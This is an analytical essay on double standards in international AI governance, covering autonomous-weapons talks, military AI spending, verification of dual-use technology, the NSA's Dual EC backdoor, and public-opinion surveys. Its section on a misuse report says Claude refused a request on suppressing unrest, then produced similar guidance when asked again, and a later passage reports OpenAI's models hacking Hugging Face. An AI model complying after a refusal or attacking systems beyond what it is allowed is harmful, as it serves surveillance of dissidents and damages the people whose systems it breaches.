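In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, recalls that some countries objected to the verb "negotiate" and that everyone settled on "elaborate". That choice shows how narrow the agreement was. Thöni expects the work to establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation.

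The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted far more supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the 98 as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding text.

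The United States or Russia could have blocked the mandate under the consensus rule, but neither did. This is weak evidence that they are willing to accept limits, because two years of drafting required little of them and each can still block the result. A majority of states could write a treaty elsewhere, as happened with landmines in 1997, but without the countries that have the technology, it would restrain few of the weapons that worry the majority.

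Even a binding agreement might not cover the army's model in the example. The draft definition in the *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the GGE on LAWS expert group, covers a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve doesn't meet that definition, because a person still decides to attack. Csernatoni criticizes UN debates for concentrating on autonomous weapons, although armies also use AI for intelligence, planning and logistics.

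An AI system that only recommends targets can still contribute to a disaster. During the war in Iran, a US strike hit a school after an algorithm reportedly selected the target. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says the strike allegedly relied on outdated data and its human overseers missed the error. Hayadan describes how automation bias can lead to such failures, as people who get used to a system's advice approve it almost automatically. So governments can promise human control, as the United States and China have both done in some form, without specifying how carefully a person must check the system's recommendations.

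### Is Britain applying a double standard?

Britain, which hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, has a new Defence Investment Plan that allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. On 24 August 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine, and a month later he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want this spending to come with safeguards, including mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces use the technology.

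The British government has serious reasons to invest in military AI. NATO members have promised to raise core defence spending to 3.5% of GDP by 2035, and the war in Ukraine has shown that a smaller army can resist a larger one with cheap, precise weapons that use AI. Some policymakers also fear relying too heavily on American systems that Washington could switch off.

Britain's diplomacy on autonomous weapons has been cautious. When asked whether Britain supported negotiating a treaty in 2027, Foreign Office minister Doughty (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons*, a written answer to Parliament, called the Geneva convention the appropriate forum and praised it as inclusive, expert and consensus-based. In a working paper that month, the United Kingdom (2025) described the expert group's discussions as "constructive and detailed". Yet two months earlier, Britain had not joined the 42 states that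 declared the draft elements ready for formal negotiations. Fourteen of those states were NATO members, as Moyes (2025) points out in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Britain may want to keep its options open while it buys such systems, or it may believe that talks without the United States and Russia would achieve nothing.

By the test given earlier, Britain has not broken a promise, because the Bletchley declaration contained none about military AI. Britain used the summit to ask others, mainly the companies that build the most advanced models, to cooperate on the risks of those models. It didn't ask China or anyone else to stop buying military AI. On autonomous weapons, it has been slow to back binding limits for any country, including itself. The charge of a double standard is therefore weak, though Britain has a conflict of interest because it buys the weapons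 whose rules it is helping to write.

Britain's spending on military AI may lead foreign governments to take its safety advocacy less seriously. The spending alone should not change their view much, however, because almost any government with similar resources and security concerns would invest in military AI, whether or not it was sincere about civilian safety.

The harder case would be a model that is both a commercial product and a military tool. The British government would presumably like Chinese developers to accept tests like those its AI Security Institute runs. A Chinese developer could refuse by saying that its model also serves national defence. If Britain rejected that excuse while letting its own defence ministry use an equally capable model without comparable tests, it would be applying a double standard. Britain could avoid this by having the institute test British military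 models too, even if the results stayed secret, and by offering to accept the same arrangement from China.

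## Hidden military and surveillance uses

A government can take another state's military exemption into account if it knows about it, but it can't do so for a programme it has never heard of. A state with no hidden programme may also be unable to prove that it has none. In the trust model, concealment that was discovered did far more damage than an open exemption. How much governments need to worry about concealment depends partly on how easy the technology is to hide, which varies widely.

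### Detection and disclosure

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, yet states have managed to agree on limits for missiles, warships and nuclear materials. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain where such agreements are possible. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It is high if the two versions look different, are made differently, are found in different places and take a long time to convert. Integration is how widely militaries and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper.

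With low distinguishability, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating. With high integration, a close look also shows them things the agreement doesn't cover, such as the weak points of other weapons or a company's trade secrets. To illustrate how the two combine with invented numbers, suppose an agreement is worth 10 points to each state. Checking it takes 2 units of inspection if the military version is easy to recognise and 6 if it isn't. Each unit reveals secrets worth 1 point for a niche technology and 3 for an integrated one.

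| | Niche | Integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets after 1970: cost 2 | Warships, tanks: cost 6 |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: cost 6 | Satellites after 1970, cyber weapons: cost 18 |

Only in the last case does inspection cost more than the agreement is worth. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. Over the next few years missiles went into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. By 1971 US intelligence could easily tell them apart, and in the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections.

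By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but they couldn't work out how to let the Soviets verify this. The Reagan administration said in a 1984 report that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the inspections it would need could reveal too much about American forces and industry.

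Nuclear plants are just as ambiguous, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But they are isolated from the rest of a country's forces, so states revealed little else when they let inspectors in. When West German officials worried about industrial espionage in 1967, their concern was limited to the nuclear industry.

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies over 29 periods. They graded 23 of the periods as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. These grades probably overstate the support a little, because the same two people graded both the technologies and the outcomes, with hindsight, and only five periods fall in the dead zone. One of those is motor vehicles, for which they record no attempt at an agreement. The satellite case is more convincing because they address the obvious rival explanation, that relations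 between the superpowers had worsened. The two sides signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while their satellite talks were making no progress, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months later.

### Four parts of AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and say that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". But they treat AI as one technology. A rule could apply to chips, data centres, model weights (the trained parameters) or uses, and some of these would be harder to control than others.

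Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, and say that most of the technologies they excluded would count as both indistinguishable and highly integrated. A chip that runs a hospital's model can also run an army's, but that matters only if the rule limits military chips. If a rule capped a country's total instead, an inspector could count chips without knowing what each one was for, though smuggling makes even counting difficult.

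The largest data centres are difficult to hide because they need huge buildings, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a town, but it is much harder to tell what they are used for. An American official made the same point about nuclear plants in 1967, saying that intelligence could often find them but that what happened inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". Inspecting a data centre that only trains one company's models might resemble inspecting a nuclear plant. Inspecting a commercial cloud centre would be harder, because banks, ministries and hospitals may all have data on the same machines.

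Model weights come closest to the dead zone. Even a very large model fits on a few hard drives, and a copy in a defence ministry looks exactly like the copy in a hospital. Converting it to military use may take a few days of further training, or just new instructions. An inspector with free access to the weights could also steal the model. Open-weight models avoid this last problem because their weights are already public, but any army can then have them, so there is little left to inspect for.

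An outsider who wants to learn how somebody uses a model needs the record of what that person asked it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer has this record, in logs that also contain the private information of millions of innocent customers. If an army runs the model on its own machines, only the army has the record.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like these, states should agree to limit behaviour rather than capabilities. Verifying a ban on AI attacks against hospitals, for example, would require evidence about attacks but no access to anyone's models. They concede that the victim can respond only after the damage. A ban of this kind would also do little about surveillance, because people often never find out they are being watched.

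### The random-number generator

Cryptographers faced the problem of hidden uses before AI negotiators did. In the 2000s, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, promoted Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers. Encryption software makes its secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

Dual EC starts from a secret number $s$ and two published points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which points can be added together. At each step it computes

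$$\text{output} = x(sQ), \qquad \text{next secret} = x(sP)$$

where $x$ means the point's first coordinate. Working backwards from $sQ$ to $s$ is practically impossible. But suppose that whoever chose the points picked $Q$ first, multiplied it by a private number $d$ and published the result as $P$. That person can take an output, recover the point $sQ$ and multiply it by $d$. The answer is $sP$, which gives the next secret and therefore every later output. (The generator drops about 16 bits of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try some 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.)

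Mathematicians in private industry pointed this out in 2007, after the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had approved Dual EC. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in which the agency sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters investigation carried by iTnews, reports that other leaked documents described how the NSA had guided Dual EC through four ISO meetings and counted its approval as a success. Reuters had also reported that the US government paid the security company RSA $10 million to include Dual EC in a widely used software kit. ISO and other bodies withdrew their endorsements. The NSA declined to discuss Dual EC with Reuters and doesn't confirm that Snowden's documents are authentic. Nobody has published the number $d$, but the circumstantial evidence is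 strong enough that cryptographers generally treat the backdoor as a fact.

### Simon and Speck

In October 2014, NSA delegates asked ISO to standardise two more of the agency's designs, Simon and Speck. These are block ciphers, which scramble data in chunks of a fixed size, and the NSA designed them for cheap devices such as door locks and light bulbs.

Many of the objections were technical. Newcastle University's *ISO/IEC SC 27, NSA, Shrimp and Crab* (2016), a British delegate's account of the April 2016 meeting, explains that one version of Speck encrypted data in blocks of only 48 bits, so users should change keys after about 100 megabytes. The ciphers were also less than three years old, and outsiders were still finding better attacks on them. But the delegates also discussed where the ciphers came from. The NSA's representatives told them to judge the designs on technical merit alone.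 Some delegates asked for proof that there was no backdoor, and the NSA replied, correctly, that nobody can prove this for any block cipher and that no cipher in the existing standards had such a proof.

That reply also weakened the NSA's case for ignoring where the ciphers came from. If tests can't rule out a backdoor, users have to rely partly on the designer's honesty, and this designer had probably planted one before. The House committees that want to restrict Chinese AI models reason the same way when they warn that ordinary tests can miss hidden behaviour.

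At the April 2016 meeting, 16 experts opposed moving the ciphers to the next stage and eight supported it. The NSA gradually made concessions, dropping the smaller versions and, in 2017, distributing a 22-page explanation of the design. Opponents found the explanation thin. *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018) accuses the agency of "constantly and systematically refusing" to give details of its design decisions. Opponents say the NSA wouldn't tell delegates whether it had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, or whether it knew of any others. In April 2018, delegates from 16 countries voted on whether to continue. Eight wanted to cancel the project, four wanted to go on and four abstained.

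The NSA said it firmly believed the ciphers were secure, and some independent experts largely agreed. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers, told Reuters that nobody had broken them but that trust in American government participants was "now non-existent". The security writer Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, also doubted that the ciphers had backdoors. The working group said its decision was not a judgement on their security.

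The NSA's position looks weak by the test used earlier for double standards. Cipher designers normally explain their choices and the attacks they tried, but the agency wanted approval without fully doing so. It could name a relevant difference, since a full answer might reveal how it breaks other people's codes. But it would hardly have let a Chinese intelligence agency standardise a cipher on those terms. In remarks quoted in a paper on East Carolina University's website, Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium, said Russian and Chinese delegates were much more cooperative when others raised concerns.

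The failure did less harm than it might have. Curtis Dukes, who had run the NSA's defensive division, told Reuters that similar ciphers already existed and that the need for new ones was theoretical. Although distrust blocked the general standard, a different committee accepted the same designs for a limited purpose. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018 ISO published standards for using them in radio-frequency tags, the small chips that warehouses use to track goods. ISO confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024, according to the standards catalogue Genorma.

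### The innocent seeds

Suspicion also spread to the elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000, which now protect a large share of internet traffic. The NSA had supplied a "seed" for each curve, a starting number that a public procedure scrambles to produce part of the curve's formula. The scrambling was supposed to show that nobody had chosen the curve by hand. But the NSA never explained where the seeds came from, so it could have tried millions until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

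In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to find out how the NSA had generated its published seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds were "just timestamps", meaning that they came from an ordinary random-number generator started from a computer's clock. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the solution three years earlier, rewrote the procedure himself to check it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The procedure yields about twice as many usable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows how the agency chose between them.

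Even if the NSA tried different start times, it had only about 63 million to choose from, because the clock readings date from 1997 and 1998 and those two years had only that many seconds. A weakness that the agency could find that way would have to be fairly common among curves, and outside mathematicians would have had to miss it for more than 25 years.

The NSA had been unable to clear itself of suspicion over the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves. Cryptographers told a story that Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the agency, had made the seeds from a joke phrase about giving him a raise. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that Solinas is said to have later tried to reconstruct them and found he had forgotten the phrase. But there was no phrase, so anyone who investigated the NSA's innocent explanation would have found it false and might reasonably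 have taken that as a sign of guilt.

Anthropic says most researchers already trusted the curves, so the practical harm was probably small. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the mathematician Cook (2026) thinks the suspicion was reasonable at the time because of Dual EC, which seems right. One act of concealment in the 2000s made people doubt the agency's honest work from several years before, and the doubt ended only because the evidence happened to be a calculation that anyone could repeat. A government accused of hiding a military AI programme will seldom have evidence that others can check this way.

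### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Suspicions of hidden military work are sometimes correct. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed such weapons on a vast scale.

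Vaynman and Volpe class modern biotechnology as widely used in the civilian economy, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. A fermenter, for example, can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. The two regard the Biological Weapons Convention as the only agreement states have managed to reach on a technology of this kind, though it had no inspections or other means of verification. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which uses the Soviet bioweapons programme as a historical comparison, says that most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the programme's real purpose only after a promotion.

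In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, and a team of American and Russian scientists then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

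Distrust also seems to have helped cause the cheating. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they were like a state in the assurance game that races because it expects the other side to race, although many of them probably wanted the weapons anyway.

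The NSA in 2017 and the Soviet Union in 1980 both denied the charges against them and withheld information that might have settled the matter. A refusal to explain is weak evidence of guilt, since innocent governments also keep secrets. Better evidence came from defectors, leaked documents, a map of victims and a repeatable calculation. None of it came from an inspection that both sides had agreed to, and most of it arrived years late.

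### Chinese security users of an American model

The most detailed public evidence of hidden AI use comes from Anthropic. Its September 2026 report describes accounts that it banned between December 2025 and August 2026 for misusing Claude. The Chinese users had evaded the company's ban on customers in China, and their cases include these:

| What the users did with Claude | Whom Anthropic links them to |
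|---|---|
| Tracked dissidents, named ten private citizens for police "control" and asked for the route of a protest march in Vancouver | City police and state security bodies |
| Compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | A government-aligned intelligence operation |
| Scored foreign news and social media posts by political sensitivity | A contractor for government clients (medium confidence) |
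| Tried to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur armed units | A contractor for state security (low confidence) |
| Built software that ranks air-defence targets, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan | A defence researcher with links to Chinese military research institutions |
| Drafted a specification and a 200-page proposal for an anti-torpedo system | A Chinese defence manufacturer, which Anthropic couldn't identify |

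The evidence of who the user was is stronger in some of these cases than in others. In the first, a police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database, which an impostor could hardly have done. In the second, a user claimed to be an information security officer for the Chinese state, which could be a boast. Instructions to act as a government analyst are even weaker evidence, because anyone can type them. The person behind the anti-torpedo proposal claimed to be an American defence manufacturer.

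Anthropic published technical indicators and some images, but outsiders can't read the conversations and have to trust its account. The company had reasons to want the attention. It supports limits on chip sales to China and is in a dispute with Chinese developers over distillation. WDBO notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the report appeared two days after a company researcher announced his resignation over safety. But Anthropic also disclosed things a company would rather not admit. Claude refused one request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, then produced much the same guidance when the user asked again. In another case it complied over many sessions.

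The report also doesn't single out America's rivals. Anthropic attributes an influence operation "with high confidence" to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner, and links a surveillance platform for Gulf customers to a firm that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean. Journalists had described that firm's products in 2023, which gives Anthropic's methods some outside support. The Chinese cases have less outside support, and Anthropic's account of them includes no response from the Chinese government or the institutions it names.

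Even if the report is accurate, it shows little about whether China would keep an agreement on AI safety. China's weapons researchers were doing what weapons researchers in most large countries do, with the best tool they could get, and no AI agreement that China has joined forbids it. The surveillance of people abroad is more serious for the states where those people live. Canada has good reason to object when a Chinese security bureau makes plans about a march in Vancouver, whatever software the bureau uses.

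### Chinese warnings about American models

Chinese authorities made a similar accusation when they told users to remove Anthropic's models because of the risk of American surveillance. This could mean that the software secretly collects data or opens a way into the user's computer, or that an American company can see what Chinese users type. Independent researchers could test the first claim by examining the program and the data it sends, and it would deserve much more weight if Beijing published enough detail for them to do so. The second claim is certainly true. Anthropic based its September report on its staff's examination of conversations from suspicious accounts, and the company says it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. It says it does this to stop misuse, and most people would probably approve of its investigating attempts to track dissidents. But a Chinese official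 could cite the same report as proof that the warning was justified.

Governments can also demand data that companies would rather keep private. Snowden's documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained foreigners' communications from American internet companies. A Chinese ministry therefore has good reason to keep its files away from any model that runs on American servers, even if the software has no hidden flaw. The American order against DeepSeek reflects the same caution. Either government would be applying a double standard if it called its own ban prudent and the other's a pretext.

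One part of the Chinese state warned people that American AI was a tool for spying, while other parts, according to Anthropic's report, apparently used it to spy on dissidents and religious leaders. This needn't be hypocrisy by any one person, since a police unit in one city doesn't write national policy, but it makes the warnings less persuasive to foreign governments.

### American military and intelligence uses

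American agencies' use of Claude is better established, because Anthropic has announced it. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China linked access* reports the company's statement that it was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified US government networks. How the agencies use these models is mostly secret. Yang (2026), in a critical article for the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, cites Western media reports that the US military used Claude to support recent operations. Those reports are weaker evidence than the company's statement, though the two are consistent.

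The US government hasn't denied wanting broad use. According to Scientific American, the Pentagon demanded that AI be available for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Fudan University's *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026) recounts that the government then told agencies to phase out the company's products. The dispute was largely public, which gave foreigners an unusually clear view of what the Pentagon wanted. They could also see that Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance protects only Americans.

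The American chip controls are meant partly to keep China from using AI for weapons, military planning and surveillance. For weapons and military planning, it is hard to name a difference between the two countries' conduct that China would accept, beyond the fact that they are rivals. The distinction is easier to defend for surveillance, because courts and legislators have some power over American agencies, and tracking a foreign army differs from listing citizens who might file complaints. But those legal protections are much weaker for foreigners abroad, who are the people other governments worry about.

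The public record also contains more Chinese cases than American ones, for a reason that has little to do with either country's behaviour. Chinese users typed their plans into a model that an American company could monitor, whereas American agencies use AI models on classified networks that no outsider can see. The number of documented cases therefore doesn't show that China hides far more.

Even this partial view may not last. The person who built the air-defence software also connected it to a model on a private network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant's account but could not switch the system off.

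## How publics and third countries respond

Few people read export notices or AI companies' misuse reports. The public usually hears about another country's conduct when one government condemns another, and the accused government often answers that its critic does the same. Diplomats call this reply whataboutism. In May 2021, Belarus forced a Ryanair airliner to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. The United States and the European Union condemned the diversion. Russia's foreign ministry replied that the United States had forced the Bolivian president's plane to land in Vienna in 2013 while looking for Edward Snowden, and told both critics to "refrain from double standards".

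Such replies could matter for AI agreements because a government that wants to punish another for breaking one may need its own voters' support.

### American voters and the charge of hypocrisy

Political scientists measured the effect of whataboutism in an online survey of 2,452 American adults in August and September 2021. Participants read two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a French presidential candidate. In the other, it held refugees in overcrowded and violent detention centres. The researchers randomly chose Russia, Turkey or Germany as the foreign country. In each story, the US government condemned the conduct and promised punishment. The foreign government then declined to comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of double standards.

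The accusations differed in how closely they matched the original offence. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with "no comment".

| What the foreign government brought up | Approval of the US response | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent US conduct, such as detention at the Mexican border | −18 | −10 |
| Similar US conduct from decades ago, such as the internment of Japanese Americans | −13 | −9 |
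| Unrelated US conduct (torture of terrorism suspects) | −7 | No significant change |

Approval fell by 22 points when Germany made the charge and by 21 when Russia did, although the researchers had expected the charge to work better coming from a friendly country. The results for Turkey were smaller and less consistent. A plausible reason the charge worked about as well coming from Russia is that it concerns the listener's own country, so people don't have to trust the Russian government to believe it.

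To find out why approval was lower, the researchers also asked participants whether they agreed with several statements about the United States. The largest measured factor was doubt that the country sincerely cared about the issue, which accounted for nearly a third of the lost approval. Doubt that it was the right country to police others accounted for about 12%, and a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent accounted for 5%. These shares depend on statistical assumptions that are hard to check, but they fit the trust model, in which a double standard does damage by changing beliefs about sincerity.

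In January 2022, the researchers ran a second survey, of 3,200 Americans, to see whether the US government could repair the damage by responding to the charge. In the election story, participants were unmoved when officials dismissed the charge as a distraction, said that American interference promotes democracy, or said they had reviewed their policies. In the refugee story, dismissing the charge did not help either, but pointing to America's wider record of taking in refugees recovered 8 points of approval, and admitting the problem and describing improvements recovered 11.

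The researchers made the charges unusually strong by telling participants that independent fact-checkers had confirmed them. Real accusations are often exaggerated, and people hear them alongside weeks of other news. The surveys also measured opinion only in the country that made the original criticism, and the researchers left open how people in third countries react to such an exchange.

Neither story involved AI, but the results suggest that replies about recent, similar conduct would hurt most. When Washington complains about distillation, Beijing can say that American developers recently did something fairly similar when they trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. That reply should do more harm than one about Guantánamo Bay. American officials would probably gain little by accusing Beijing of changing the subject.

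### Chinese opinion and American tariffs

In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2022) report three online surveys in China, with around 3,000 respondents each. The surveys asked whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, on a scale from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot). Before answering, some respondents read a reminder that the United States had raised its own barriers.

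| Survey | Average score: no reminder | Average score: reminder | Wanted higher barriers: no reminder | Wanted higher barriers: reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019, during a truce in the trade war | 6.6 | About 5.9 | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019, after new US tariffs | About 4.3 | 3.6 | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021, under President Biden | 4.5 | About 3.6 | 52% | 70% |

The reminder had a similar effect under two American presidents and at very different points in the dispute. Among people who read no reminder, the drop of about two points between the first two surveys suggests that real tariffs also had an effect, although other things changed in those months.

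In the second survey, some respondents read that the United States had raised tariffs on all its main trading partners, and others that it had singled out China. The second group was slightly more protectionist, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. If people in China react to AI rules the same way, Washington can't expect much goodwill for a restriction that covers every foreigner. Mentioning common rules did help a little. Respondents who also read that retaliation would violate WTO rules scored 0.4 points higher than those who read only about the tariffs.

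For third countries, the most important finding is that the reminder lowered support for trade in general more than support for trade with the United States, by 0.90 points compared with 0.17 in the 2021 survey. Each point of support for trade with the United States was associated with 0.45 points of support for trade in general, so the wish to retaliate explains about 0.08 points (0.17 × 0.45), or 9%, of the fall in support for trade in general. Steinberg and Tan attribute much of the rest to generalised reciprocity, in which people treated badly by one partner become less cooperative with everyone.

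That 9% may be too low. Respondents who read no reminder already rated trade with the United States only 2.6 on average, which left less room for the rating to fall. The order of the questions could also have hidden part of the effect, though Steinberg and Tan calculate that even then retaliation would explain less than 40%. The remainder includes every other reason for turning against trade, such as a new fear of depending on foreigners, so it isn't a direct measure of generalised reciprocity.

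Steinberg and Tan also asked about technology in their first two surveys. Respondents who read about American restrictions on high-tech products were much less supportive of technology cooperation with foreign firms. Among 1,216 people in Argentina, a reminder of new US tariffs lowered support for freer trade by 7.6 percentage points.

The Chinese respondents were younger and better educated than the population, and none of them considered a safety rule or took part in a negotiation. Beijing watches public opinion on trade and cited it when it retaliated in 2018, but it can ignore the public much more freely on technical matters such as model testing, which few people follow. If the results carry over to AI at all, American export controls could make Chinese citizens warier of a safety agreement with Europe, even though Europe had no part in most of those controls.

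### Kicking away the ladder

Governments of developing countries have their own version of the double-standard charge. The German economist Friedrich List wrote in 1841 that a nation that has climbed to greatness kicks away the ladder so that others can't follow. He meant Britain, which had used tariffs to build up its industries and then recommended free trade to everyone else. Ha-Joon Chang revived the phrase in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), accusing rich countries of forbidding the policies that had made them rich.

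Applied to AI, the argument is that today's leading companies trained their early models without compulsory tests or licences. Now that they are ahead, they and some of their governments want audits, secure storage for model weights and limits on who can buy the best chips. A start-up in Nairobi can't afford the audits that a company with billions in revenue can, and limits on open-weight models would also take away its cheapest way to catch up.

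Pakistan came close to making this argument at the UN Security Council in September 2026, when it warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for shared rules at the same meeting, and Roytburg observes that the kind of rules they wanted would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet.

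The charge is weak against tests for the most powerful models, because a company that adapts an existing model to Swahili falls far below the threshold in a law like the EU's. The leaders also have to pass the tests again with every new model, whereas Britain had stopped needing its tariffs. The charge is stronger against chip limits, which restrict what a country can build however carefully it would build it.

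Restrictions on open-weight models are a harder case. Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, a company that distributes such models. He told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models. Those models' safeguards blocked the work, so his staff used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but a hospital in a poor country could easily run into the same problem.

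Supporters of safety rules reply that poorer states are also exposed to AI harms and often have less protection. Few could investigate a breach like the one in Australia, and few have a market large enough to make a foreign developer cooperate. A rule that made developers test their agents and report incidents would protect these states at almost no cost to their budgets. Some people in developing countries want more caution. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Rachel Adams, the founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, said, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down" (Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*). Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that keeping human control over AI was the top priority.

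Pakistan's two statements are compatible, because a state can want protection from dangerous AI and still suspect that a particular rule is meant to keep it behind. Exposure to harm is a good reason to have rules, but it doesn't settle who should write them or pay for the tests.

### The nuclear bargain

Some people compare AI rules with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is openly based on a double standard. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts inspections. In return, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to help with obtaining it and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

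India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and called it discriminatory. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then tightened their export rules for treaty members too, and some members complained that they were losing the access to nuclear technology they had been promised. In 2008, largely at American urging, the suppliers made an exception for India, which was still outside the treaty. States that had joined and kept their promises had reason to resent the exception.

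Yet about 190 states have joined the treaty, so an unequal rule can win very wide acceptance. Most governments had no realistic plan to build a bomb, so they gave up little by accepting the unequal terms, and they feared a neighbour's bomb more than they minded the privileges of five distant powers. Governments could lose much more by staying behind in AI, because they want it for farming, health and economic growth.

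The exchange of restraint for peaceful access would also be harder to copy for AI. A nuclear supplier can provide a reactor and inspect the fuel, but the AI model that helps a country's programmers may be the same one that helps its hackers. The nearest equivalent is access over the internet, with the model staying on the developer's servers. In June 2026, foreign customers saw how quickly the American government could cut off that access. An AI version of the bargain would therefore need a promise of continued access that the supplier could not easily withdraw, and probably some restraint by the leading countries themselves. If that restraint doesn't follow, other countries will remember it for a long time, as they have the nuclear powers' slow progress on disarmament.

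### New Delhi and the United Nations

India hosted the fourth AI summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. The 2023 meeting in Britain had "safety" in its title, but India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit. India chose three themes, which Carnegie India used as the title of its paper *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026). The American delegation came to sell American AI. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as saying, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," by which he meant everything from chips upwards.

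India joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on minerals and semiconductors, at a ceremony in New Delhi (Ratna, in *India, AI and America’s new 'Global South' strategy*). It later stayed out of the organisation that China founded in Shanghai, although Russia, Brazil, South Africa and other BRICS partners joined (The Week, 2026). India did not act as though it distrusted Washington's motives above all else. Its choices are easy to explain without any theory about AI safety, because it has long-standing disputes with China and a large software industry that depends on American customers.

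Broad support for a UN resolution is weaker evidence of what governments think than it appears. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI without a vote and, a few months later, a Chinese one by consensus. Consensus means only that no government objected strongly enough to stop a non-binding text. Governments gave up almost nothing by endorsing both resolutions and didn't have to choose between them.

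The list of sponsors is a little more informative. According to Basu, China's resolution came from a group of eighty countries and UN bodies that China and Zambia lead together. The group also runs seminars on AI skills, which give developing countries a practical reason to take part.

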